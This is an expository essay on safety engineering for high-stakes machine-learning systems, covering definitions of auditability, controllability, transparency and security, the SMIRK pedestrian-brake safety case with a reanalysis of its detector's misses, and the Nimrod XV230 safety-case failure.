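# Auditability, Controllability, Transparency and Security in High-Stakes Machine Learning Systems

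## The four properties and the vocabulary of safety engineering

Machine learning produces software by having an algorithm adjust the parameters of a mathematical model until the model fits a large set of examples. The resulting learned model can detect pedestrians in camera images or tumours on scans, tasks for which nobody has managed to write adequate rules by hand. Engineers now build such models into cars, aircraft systems and medical equipment, and banks and public offices use them in decisions about people. These uses are high-stakes because an error can kill or ruin someone.

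*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) similarly distinguishes wrong diagnoses, loan decisions and prison sentences, which do real damage, from a web portal putting the wrong news story at the top, which harms nobody. It also notes that a portal's developers can measure its average performance over millions of clicks, while a medical model may make only a few predictions, about patients who may not resemble those in its training data. Developers therefore tend to know the least about error rates in the applications where errors do the most harm.

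Laws, standards and engineering guides call for high-stakes systems to be auditable, controllable, transparent and secure. The concerns behind these words are older than machine learning. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, traces most rigorous safety engineering to the years after the Second World War, when civil aviation, nuclear power, the chemical industry and the American missile programmes each developed their own methods. Whether those methods can work for learned models depends partly on what the four words mean, and official texts define them differently.

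### Four properties and their rival definitions

Auditability is the extent to which an independent party can examine how developers built a system, what the system did and why someone approved it. Certification authorities need it before a system enters service, and accident investigators and courts need it afterwards, sometimes long after the original developers have left. A simple check is to pick an old output at random and ask the operator for the input, the model version and the training data behind it. This tests what engineers call traceability, the ability to follow an output back to its origins or a requirement forward to its implementation and tests.

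Controllability is the extent to which a person or another mechanism can prevent, correct or stop a system's behaviour in time to avoid harm. Drivers, pilots and nurses need it while the system is running, but designers have to provide for it much earlier. It can be tested by measuring how long an intervention takes, from the first sign of trouble to the end of the danger, and comparing that with how long the trouble takes to become harm. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) sets out four conditions for control. A controller needs a goal, including the safety limits it has to enforce; a means of acting on the system; a way of observing the system's state; and a model of how the system behaves. A supervisor who has a brake pedal but does not know when the software is likely to misjudge a scene can act on the system but lacks an adequate model of it.

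A system is transparent to a person if they can get the information about it that they need for their task, such as its purpose, data, limits and the reasons for its decisions. A hospital considering a diagnostic model needs to know which patients the developer tested it on, a doctor using the model needs to know when to distrust it, and a patient may want the reasons for one decision. The model's source code would not help any of them much. One can test transparency by giving an intended user the instructions and asking under what conditions the system should stay switched off.

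Security is protection against people who deliberately try to make a system fail, misbehave or leak information. The textbook chapter *Safety* describes an attack in which someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a model reads it as a speed limit. This is a security problem because the attack is deliberate, whereas fog on the camera lens that led to the same crash would be a safety problem. Operators need security for as long as the system exists, starting with the collection of training data, which an attacker can corrupt. Under the principle of least privilege, each component gets only the access it needs. A reviewer can apply this principle by listing everything a component can read or change and crossing out whatever its task does not require.

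Other texts use different sets of properties. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) for a working group of French industrial firms and research institutes that included Airbus, Renault, Thales and the railway company SNCF. It defines auditability as the extent to which the development and verification process can be independently examined. This definition does not cover what the system did in service, which is the first thing an accident investigator wants to know. Its eight properties also include explainability, robustness and specifiability (whether a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely), but not controllability, and it puts cybersecurity outside its scope. The group omitted these because it looked mainly at the learned component, and controls such as an emergency stop belong to the surrounding system.

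European law gives transparency a much wider meaning. Under Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, transparency includes traceability, explainability, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, and informing those affected about their rights (quoted in *Transparency Obligations*, a commentary on the Act). The Act's *Recital 72* adds that deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, should be able to understand how it works. An engineer would probably class traceability as part of auditability instead.

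Controllability has its own technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024). It covers observing a system's state, moving the system from one state to another, and the process and cost of transferring control. It also covers uncertainty during the transfer, which everyday discussions of "human oversight" rarely mention. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) groups the properties differently. It discusses AI agents, which plan and carry out sequences of actions with software tools, and lists tamper-evident logs and human override pathways together under accountability and auditability. A supplier could therefore meet a demand for "auditability" under one of these texts and fail it under another with the same product.

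### Hazard, risk and integrity level

Safety engineers have a more settled vocabulary, though some of its terms depart from ordinary speech.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that moves too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. The robot harms no one if the pavement is empty, but engineers still focus on the hazard because they can redesign the robot and cannot control who walks there. Dobbe follows Leveson in limiting "hazard" to states that the system should never be in, and stresses the same advantage, that designers can remove such states.

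Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, treats a system as safe if its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. That level also changes over time. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted dangers that airline passengers today would not.

An integrity level sets how rigorous development must be, according to the risk if the function fails. A common industrial scale runs from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for traffic lights at a junction and SIL 4 for an aircraft's electronic flight controls. Civil aviation grades functions from E up to A, with higher grades for functions whose loss would have worse consequences. Qualifying learned models for any level on such scales has been difficult. According to Delseny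 and colleagues, the European railway software standard EN 50128 accepted artificial intelligence only at SIL 0, for work such as fault prediction and maintenance support.

Verification checks that developers built the system to its requirements, and validation checks that the requirements were the right ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows the difference, although the paper uses it to make a point about how organisations perceive risk. An American health-care model selected patients for extra care by using their past medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Such a model could predict costs accurately and pass verification. Only validation would catch the mistake, because it compares the requirement with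 the programme's purpose.

### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Reliability is the probability that a system meets its specification for a stated time under stated conditions. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson argues that reliability must be kept separate from safety. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because they worked as intended in conditions they weren't designed for. A chemical plant that makes its product year after year while leaking toxins is also reliable but unsafe.

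Her example of a pressure tank shows that making a system more reliable can make it less safe. If an engineer thickens the walls so that the tank bursts only well above its working pressure, ruptures become rarer and the tank is more reliable. But a rupture may then happen at a much higher pressure than a thinner tank could have held, which makes the explosion worse. If *p* is the probability of a rupture and *c* the damage it does, the risk is roughly *p* × *c*. Thicker walls lower *p* but raise *c*, so if *p* halves while *c* triples, the risk rises by half. The remedy in the chapter *Safety* is a valve that releases gas before the pressure becomes dangerous. With the valve, a tank can be safe even if its walls are thin and less reliable.

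Raising a model's accuracy resembles thickening the walls, in that it makes errors rarer but does not change what happens when one occurs. People may also respond to the improvement by taking more risk. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. The analogy is limited, because there is no general reason to expect a more accurate model's remaining errors to be worse. It still explains why accuracy alone cannot establish whether a system is safe.

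Leveson argues more broadly that safety is a property of the whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, rather than of any single component. Leveson supports this with an accident at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water into the reactor. The programmers had instructions to make the computer leave every control as it was and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer did exactly that. However, catalyst had just gone in and the water flow had only begun to rise, so freezing the controls kept the flow low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Since every component had worked, a better computer would not have prevented the accident, but opening the water valve before the catalyst valve would have.

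Component reliability can still be a useful basis for safety. Leveson herself reports that commercial aviation has succeeded by tracing each hazard to particular components and giving each of them a reliability target. She attributes part of that success to the slow pace of change in aircraft designs, which lets the industry learn from each accident. Nuclear engineers rely on several independent barriers and can then calculate a very low probability that all of them fail together, though she observes that software undermines the assumption of independence. Learned models seem unlikely to offer either slow change or independence, because developers can retrain a model within weeks, and two models trained on the same data may well fail on the same inputs.

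Kroll and colleagues use the system view to criticise current practice in AI. They argue that scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness describe a component, and are necessary but not enough to establish that a deployed system is safe. The system view produces judgements more readily than numbers, a drawback its defenders acknowledge. Leveson puts qualitative analysis first because the figures usually do not exist early in a design. A regulator deciding whether a product may go on sale will want something firmer, which is one reason accuracy scores remain appealing.

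### Four old strategies, applied to learned models

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety-engineering literature and sorted them into four categories.

- **Inherently safe design** removes the hazard. An airship without hydrogen cannot burn as a hydrogen airship does.
- **Safety reserves** add strength beyond the expected need. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice its expected maximum load.
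- **Safe fail** means that the system stays safe when it stops working. A dead man's handle stops the train if the driver falls asleep.
- **Procedural safeguards** are measures outside the core design, such as training, audits and posted warnings.

Hansson justifies building a bridge twice as strong as the calculation requires by distinguishing risk, where the probabilities are known, as at a roulette table, from uncertainty, where they are not. The calculation may rest on a wrong theory or overlook a way the bridge could fail, and it can hardly correct for the possibility that it is mistaken. The *Titanic* carried lifeboats for about half the people on board because its builders trusted the watertight compartments.

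Varshney brought this distinction to machine learning. Training normally selects the model *h* with the lowest average loss over the available examples, where "loss" is a numerical penalty for each wrong answer. With enough examples, that average approaches the expected loss on new data, provided the new data come from the same source. The method therefore addresses risk but not uncertainty. The data in use may differ from the training data, which is called distribution shift. Some kinds of input may be missing from the examples, so the model's answers there depend on its built-in assumptions. If a clinic uses the model on only a handful of patients, the average loss for those patients may also be far from the expected loss.

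His counterpart to inherently safe design is to use models that people can read and to exclude input features that have no causal connection with the outcome. An expert who can see that a model relies on a quirk of the data can remove that quirk. The follow-up paper *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016) adds that an explanation generated afterwards for an opaque model does not count, because it is not the rule that produced the prediction. The parallel with the airship is loose, because removing hydrogen eliminates the risk of a hydrogen fire, whereas a readable model still makes mistakes and only gives people a better chance of finding some of them beforehand.

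The machine-learning version of safety reserves is more exact. Let θ be what the developer does not know, such as which population the model will be used on. *R*(*h*, θ) is the expected loss of model *h* if θ is the truth, and *R\**(θ) is the lowest expected loss any model could reach if the developer knew θ. The developer then chooses *h* to minimise a worst case over θ instead of the average loss. This worst case is the largest value of either *R*(*h*, θ) / *R\**(θ), which corresponds to a safety factor, or *R*(*h*, θ) − *R\**(θ), which corresponds to a safety margin.

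Suppose that 95% of the training data come from hospital A and 5% from hospital B, and that the best achievable error rates are 2% at A and 4% at B. One model has error rates of 2% at A and 12% at B, and another has 3% and 5%. Ordinary training selects the first model because its average error is 2.5%, against 3.1% for the second. But the first model's error rate at hospital B is three times the best achievable, while the second model's is at most one and a half times the best at either hospital. The robust method therefore selects the second. It cannot protect against a hospital C that was left out of the possible values of θ. A bridge builder's safety factor of 2, by contrast, gives some protection against unforeseen causes, at least when they act as extra load.

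For safe fail, Varshney proposes the reject option, in which the model declines to answer when its confidence is low and a person decides. Many classifiers report low confidence near the boundary between two classes, which makes sense where there are plenty of training examples. Far from any example, however, distance from the boundary means very little, and a model can be confidently wrong. Varshney therefore advises sending cases with unusual combinations of features to a person every time. This requires a way to recognise such cases, and the National Academies warn that novelty detection is never perfect, because a network learns to represent only the aspects of its inputs that its training task required.

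Procedural safeguards carry over to machine learning with the least change. Varshney lists software that warns inexperienced users against setting up a model incorrectly, and public audits of open-source code. He adds that open code is not enough, because a model's behaviour depends as much on the data as on the program.

### What learned models upset

Conventional safety-critical software depends on a chain of documents. Engineers write down what the program must do, link each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code until they have exercised all of it. Learned models disrupt each of these steps.

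The first difficulty is writing the specification. Nobody can define in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a car, so developers supply examples instead. The National Academies conclude that the data then act as the specification, which will always be incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. A model may satisfy the examples and still learn the wrong thing. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a mismatch between the designer's objectives and what the model learned.

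Machine learning also makes tracing harder. In ordinary software, a reviewer can point to the lines that carry out a given requirement and question any line that has no requirement behind it. A neural network has no lines for "yield to pedestrians", only a very large number of parameters, all of which may contribute to every output. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, suggest treating the training data, and even the model's structure and parameters, as detailed requirements. This restores a paper trail from the system's requirements to the data, but does not show which examples produced which behaviour. Researchers have also built tools that display what a network responds to, but Mohseni and colleagues found that designers mostly use them to improve their networks and seldom to support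 a safety assessment.

Test coverage is also much less informative for neural networks. Standards for high-integrity code require tests to execute every statement and branch, or to show that each condition in a decision independently affects the result. These measures work because the branches reflect what the programmer intended. A typical neural network performs nearly the same arithmetic on every input, so a test on one image can execute almost all of the code while providing almost no evidence about how the network will handle the next image. Mathematical proof is an alternative in principle, but Mohseni and colleagues note that, except for small models with few inputs, verifying a deep network is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known.

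In practice, developers narrow the problem by defining an operational design domain, the conditions such as roads, weather and speeds in which the system is meant to work, and they try to cover that domain with training and test data. More than half of existing software safety methods may also still be useful, since an analysis of automotive practice cited by Mohseni and colleagues found that about 40% do not apply to learned models.

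### A hypothesis about what carries over

Each of the four properties is related to older concepts in safety and security engineering. The table pairs them as a hypothesis and gives the kind of finding from a real system that would count against each pairing. In the table, an interlock is a device that blocks an action until some condition holds, such as one that keeps train doors shut until the train has stopped. A run-time monitor is a simpler, separately checked component that watches a learned component in use and can override it.

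| Property | Established counterparts | What would count against the pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | Development and test records, event logs, review by an independent assessor | The records are complete, and a competent reviewer still cannot judge whether approval was justified |
| Controllability | Interlocks, manual overrides, run-time monitors, safe states | The person or monitor has the power to intervene and learns of the error too late |
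| Transparency | Written specifications, operating limits, instructions for use | The limits are on paper, and neither the system nor its users can tell when it has crossed them |
| Security | Threat analysis, access control, least privilege | An attack arrives as ordinary input to a component that has legitimate access |

The pairings are probably stronger for controllability and security than for auditability and transparency. An override or an access rule acts on a model from outside and works the same way whether or not anyone understands the model, while independent review and written specifications depend much more on being able to say what the model is supposed to do. However, an override helps only if something triggers it, and the trigger is often another learned component. The National Academies point out that a detector which uses machine learning to tell whether a car is still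 within its operating limits will make errors of its own. The override also needs a safe state to move to, a condition in which the hazard is gone or tolerable. A nuclear plant can shut down, but as Leveson remarks, an aircraft in flight does not always have that option.

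## A safety case for a pedestrian-detection brake

A car can reach a safe state more easily than an aircraft because it can usually stop. But a car that brakes hard for no reason can kill someone, so an automatic emergency brake has to react to pedestrians and ignore traffic cones. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built such a brake, called SMIRK, in a driving simulator and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians in camera images.

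Borg and colleagues also published the code, the data and a complete safety case for the learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Because everything is public, outsiders can check the argument against the numbers. Borg and colleagues believe theirs was the first fully open safety case for a learned component in a driver-assistance system.

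### Why integrity-level tables fit learned models badly

Industrial safety standards usually regulate software through tables that list the techniques required at each step of development for a function's safety integrity level (SIL). Adler and Klaes (2022) asked whether this approach could work for learned models in industrial machinery. Their paper, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, came out of ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI.

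The existing tables cover hand-written code, so they are little use for a neural network. Standards bodies could add new tables for machine learning, but Adler and Klaes see two obstacles. A new table should give as much protection at each level as the old one, and nobody has measured how much the old one gives. The standards do set a target failure probability for each level, but engineers apply it only to random hardware faults, such as a worn-out relay. Software faults count as systematic, meaning they come from mistakes in development and recur under the same conditions. The standards do not measure how many of these faults the listed techniques prevent.

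The targets are also hard to meet. A SIL 4 function may fail only once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, whereas common classifiers get between one in ten and one in a thousand inputs wrong, even after their developers have taken many of the usual precautions. These error rates are 10 to 10,000 times higher than the target. The comparison is rough because a brake receives many images of the same pedestrian and can still work if one is misclassified. However, errors on successive images tend to occur together, so the extra images help less than they would if the errors were independent.

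Adler and Klaes add that the old rules suit simple protective devices, such as a light barrier that shuts down a machine when someone reaches in. A mobile robot that steers around people has to predict where they will go, and its safety depends on many assumptions about its surroundings. If it uses an infrared camera to detect workers, for example, their clothing must let enough heat through.

International standards bodies have tried to keep as much of the old system as they can. Their technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), classifies AI along two scales. The usage level runs from A1, where AI can make decisions automatically inside a safety-related system, to D, where engineers have separated the AI so well that it cannot affect the safety function. The technology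 class depends on the available methods:

- Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards.
- Class II covers AI for which those standards fall short but additional methods can fill the gap.
- Class III covers AI for which no known methods reduce the risk enough.

Components of the same product can fall into different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network are ordinary software and can be class I, while the trained network is more likely to be class II or III. To put the network in class II, someone has to show that the additional methods are good enough, which is most of what an assessor wants to know. The scheme is therefore more useful for identifying which components need scrutiny than for approving a product.

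TR 5469 describes methods but imposes no requirements. A successor series, TS 22440, is meant to impose them. DIN, the German standards institute, describes Part 1 in its project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC listing for *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

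### Goals, strategies and evidence

Adler and Klaes would replace the tables with assurance cases, of which safety cases are one kind. The developer would have to argue that the chosen measures are sufficient for this system, starting with why it needs a learned model at all and how the design limits the harm when the model is wrong.

Safety cases are an established format, especially in Britain. Offshore oil operators there have had to write them since the inquiry into the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The British armed forces followed only in 2002, according to *The folly of 'paper safety'*, an article by the consultancy Risktec. Nuclear power, railways and medicine also use safety cases, and AI companies have begun to use the format for language models.

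A written safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and a reader can easily lose track of the argument. Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, is a way to show the argument as a diagram. The elements below come from SMIRK's safety case.

| Element | What it holds | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim that someone could dispute | The trained model meets the safety requirements that apply to it |
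| Strategy | The reasoning that divides a goal into smaller goals | Argue separately about missed pedestrians and needless braking |
| Context | Information that fixes what the claim means | The roads, weather and speeds for which SMIRK is designed |
| Assumption | Something the argument takes for granted | The engineers defined the safety requirements correctly |
| Solution | Evidence | The results of tests on images that the developers never used |

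A reader starts with the top goal and follows the arrows down. Each goal is supported by a strategy and several smaller goals, until the goals are small enough for evidence to support directly. The top goal holds if all the smaller goals hold, the strategies are sound and the assumptions are true.

The assumption in the table matters because SMIRK's requirements came from an earlier hazard analysis. If that analysis missed a hazard, the system could be dangerous even if every box in the diagram is correct.

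### One requirement through six stages

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds, the network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it detects one, SMIRK runs two more checks. One tests whether the object resembles anything in the training data, and the other applies common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians cannot be in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

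The operational design domain is deliberately easy. SMIRK operates at up to 70 km/h in clear daylight on an otherwise empty country road, with at most one upright pedestrian moving in a straight line at a constant speed.

For the safety case, Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages and requires 34 documents, data sets and other items. The requirement against needless braking shows how these items connect.

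**Scoping** determines which of the system's hazards the learned component has to control. Workshop participants identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which would probably be fatal, but the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. This could also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

The requirements make the hazards testable. To prevent ghost braking, the component must reject input that does not resemble the training data. The team then set a limit of 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres, or one in every thousand images. They took this kind of limit from earlier research rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of crashes. A reviewer can therefore check whether SMIRK meets the limit, but the case offers little evidence that the limit is strict enough.

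Scripts generated the data, which consisted of 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with geometric shapes. The simulator offered only eight human figures, so the team divided them up to prevent the network from passing a test by remembering a figure. The development data included a casually dressed man, a businessman, a woman in business-casual clothes and a cylinder as an example of something to ignore. The team reserved a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for the final tests.

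**Learning** covers training and the developers' own tests. The team trained a standard network, YOLOv5s, and set its confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian so that false positives stayed at 0.1% on development images. When tested on new figures and shapes, the network produced 444 false positives in 105,588 images (0.42%), mostly by mistaking cones and spheres for people, so it failed the requirement by itself. With the check for unfamiliar objects, 13 false positives remained (0.012%).

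**Verification** repeats the tests with people and data that played no part in development. Engineers from another company in the project found 330 false positives in 158,066 images (0.21%) without the check and 23 (0.015%) with it. All 23 were pedestrians rather than shapes, but the network had drawn their boxes badly, and 21 of them were within 50 metres of the car. The scoring rule divides the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, and counts any result below 0.5 as a false positive. Braking for a badly outlined pedestrian in the car's path would be correct, so not every false positive in this test would cause ghost braking.

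For **deployment**, the team put the component into the simulated car. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenes with a shape in its path. In 25 scenes with a pedestrian, it always began braking at the first possible image. It also passed when the team varied the numbers in all these scenes by up to 10%. But it hit the pedestrian twice. In one scene, a person 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), and SMIRK had barely slowed the car when it hit them. Both collisions count as passes because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent. No software could have stopped the car in the less than 20 metres available, but the example shows that a system can pass the test and still hit a pedestrian at nearly full speed.

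### What the anomaly detector cost

SMIRK meets its limit on false positives only because of its check for unfamiliar objects, a run-time monitor called an out-of-distribution detector. The detector uses a second neural network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image to a small fraction of its size and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder was fitted only to the training images, so it should reconstruct familiar objects well and unfamiliar ones badly. The detector averages the squared pixel differences between each image *x* and its reconstruction *x′*, and rejects the object if the result exceeds 0.004.

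When the team fed in the whole camera image, the road and sky obscured the difference between a person and a cone, so they used only the area around the detected object, stretched to a standard shape. The detector was also unreliable at close range, so SMIRK ignores it for anything nearer than 10 metres. Beyond that distance, once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK will not brake for it even if later images look normal.

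The detector also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, SMIRK's miss rate in the verification images rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the limit of 7%. Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. But their published counts show that almost all the extra misses involved one pedestrian figure. Each figure in the table appears in about 69,300 images.

| Figure | Misses by the network alone | Misses with the detector |
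|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

SMIRK mostly missed the child beyond 80 metres, outside the range that the requirements cover, but nearly all its misses of the worker were close to the car. Of the 2,927 misses within 50 metres, 249 were of the child and at most 87 were of the businesswoman, so at least 2,591 were of the worker. Each figure appears in roughly 30,700 images at this range, so SMIRK missed the worker about 8.4% of the time. That is above the 7% limit, which the team applied to all pedestrians together. The team also checked the child separately, because they regarded the child as the hardest case, and found a miss rate of only 0.8%.

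The detector probably treated the worker as an anomaly because nobody in the development data wore work clothes. The monitor that was supposed to make SMIRK safer thus made it less likely to brake for people who work on roads. The tests in the simulated car did not reveal this. SMIRK braked in all eight runs with the worker (four of the 25 pedestrian scenes and their four variations), but eight runs can easily miss a fault of this size.

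Auditability is meant to allow this kind of check, which was possible only because the team published results for each figure. An assessor who saw only the overall miss rate would have had no reason to ask about construction workers. The same records also contain a small error. One results table gives the misses within 50 metres as 2,972, but the 165 original misses and the 2,762 that the detector added total 2,927.

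### What simulation leaves unproven

A miss rate depends on the mix of cases in the test as well as on the model. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, sets this out formally. Let *A*(*i*) mean that an input *i* lies within the conditions for which engineers designed the system, and *G*(*i*) that the system responds to it acceptably. The system is safe enough if

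P(*G* | *A*) ≥ *AC*,

where *AC* is the lowest acceptable probability and P reflects how often each input occurs in real use. Nobody knows those frequencies for a public road. Testers therefore measure the share λ of test inputs on which the system fails, and check whether 1 − λ is high enough. This treats every test input as equally likely.

A third of the pedestrian images in SMIRK's verification data show the construction worker. The miss rate within 50 metres would be below 0.3% on a road where everyone resembled the businesswoman, but it could be above 8% beside roadworks. The published rate of 3.2% is correct for the test set but may not match the rate on any actual road. Burton recommends adding other kinds of evidence to the measured rate, such as studies of the model's weaknesses and of how well later checks catch its errors.

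Simulation adds further uncertainty. SMIRK's simulated world contains only what a script places there, and the scenery hardly changes apart from drifting clouds. The network has therefore learned to distinguish people from cylinders, but has never been exposed to deer, road signs or bin bags. Borg and colleagues regard this lack of realistic negative examples as one of their main lessons. The radar is also simplified, with every pedestrian returning the same signal and every shape returning the signal of a plain sphere. Some of the same researchers had earlier run very similar tests in two simulators and obtained considerably different results.

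The safety case also leaves out deliberate attacks, because it follows ISO 21448, which excludes them. This car-industry standard covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate. The team warns against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car fairly well, and the work on data and deployment to change most.

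The companies in the project were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. That is reasonable for an open research project, but investigators would want that information after a real crash.

### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft type, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

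The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a very hot air duct near a fuel tank. The danger had existed for decades. The safety case was meant to find such dangers, and Haddon-Cave considered its preparation the best opportunity anyone had to prevent the accident.

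The review called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left 40% of its listed hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and QinetiQ approved the work without having read the reports. Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a general belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case became paperwork to confirm that belief.

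Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "Risk Cases". According to Risktec, these should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. Britain also set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator of defence aviation. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's procurement body, counts this among the review's most significant outcomes. SMIRK's case is home-grown and accessible, but hardly succinct. AMLAS required 34 items for one component on an empty road, and Borg and colleagues remark on how large the case became.

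### Arguing for safety, and arguing against it

Nancy Leveson thinks that the safety case format itself, and not just carelessness, encourages failures like the one in the Nimrod's safety case. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She prefers the attitude of traditional hazard analysis, in which engineers assume that the system can cause harm and try to find out how.

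SMIRK gives her objection some support. Its makers were open and conscientious, and had independent engineers run the final tests. They still compared an average with a limit, found that it passed, and did not discuss the construction worker. Someone assigned to show that SMIRK was dangerous would probably have looked first for the group for which it performed worst.

Defenders of safety cases have several replies, one of which is to include objections in the argument itself. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) describes the use of "defeaters", which are attacks on particular claims or pieces of evidence. A defeater for SMIRK might be that the detector rejects people in unfamiliar clothing. The team could answer it only with results broken down by clothing, and those would have exposed the problem. Defeaters weaken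 Leveson's objection considerably, provided that someone can think of them and has a reason to want them to succeed.

Independent review supplies such a person, at least in principle. The Nimrod's adviser was nominally independent but did not read the reports, so a reviewer's diligence matters as much as the appointment. Even a diligent reviewer has no agreed, objective criteria for accepting a safety case for machine learning, and the experts whom Adler and Klaes consulted worried that two auditors could therefore reach different verdicts on the same case. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well, and suppliers may want to keep the internal details of their arguments secret. Checklists are cheaper and quicker, which helps explain why industry still uses them.

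Another reply is that engineers should revise a safety case as they learn how the system behaves in use. This suits learned models especially well because the conditions around them change and developers retrain them often. It also creates a lot of work, which several recent papers try to reduce.

### Templates and running updates

Argument patterns are templates that engineers fill in for their own system. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two for cars that follow spoken or written instructions. Engineers use one pattern to argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as a passenger telling it to reverse while someone is standing behind it, and the other to argue that it carries out safe ones. Both patterns divide the claim by driving situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing. The researchers used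 them to build a safety case for SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator.

The second pattern is useful because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first. Templates also help teams learn about hazards that others have already found. But a team can fill them in without thinking hard about its own system, much as the Nimrod's engineers did with their paperwork.

Other researchers want to update the confidence in a claim automatically while the system is running. They attach safety performance indicators to the claims, an idea from the autonomous-vehicle standard UL 4600. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim. Herd and Heinemann express confidence as three numbers that add up to one. With *r* observations in favour of a claim and *s* against it,

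belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Herd and Heinemann's example is a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in testing. Belief in the detector is 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty about 0.001. If engineers kept counting in the same way, ten further misses in a row would lower belief only to 0.952, although such a run might mean that the car had entered conditions it cannot handle. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a rule that moves belief to disbelief as soon as violations occur and rebuilds belief gradually when there are none. The rule deliberately departs from standard probability theory, so the result is better suited to raising an alarm than to estimating how often the detector fails.

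Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, address the averaging that hid SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as a rainy, windy night, and keep a separate estimate for each one. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it is likely to occur. When they applied this method to a detector trained on real street images, they found weaknesses in particular situations that a single overall failure rate concealed. However, dividing the data this way leaves less evidence for each situation. Three yes-or-no conditions produce eight situations, but ten produce 1,024, many of which will have hardly any data.

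People disagree about how far to trust such numbers. Adler and Klaes cite a review of techniques for quantifying confidence in safety arguments, which found "no plausible justification" for using them to decide whether a critical system should go into service. One possible reason for caution is that a rule that raises confidence whenever nothing goes wrong would have given the Nimrod an excellent score after 30 years of successful flying. An indicator for fuel leaking near the hot duct might have lowered that score, but someone would first have had to recognise the danger.

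## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

The tests of SMIRK could only sample its behaviour, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. An aircraft collision-avoidance system works from a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed, so engineers can state exactly what it should do across a whole range of values. Sometimes they can also prove that a neural network does it.

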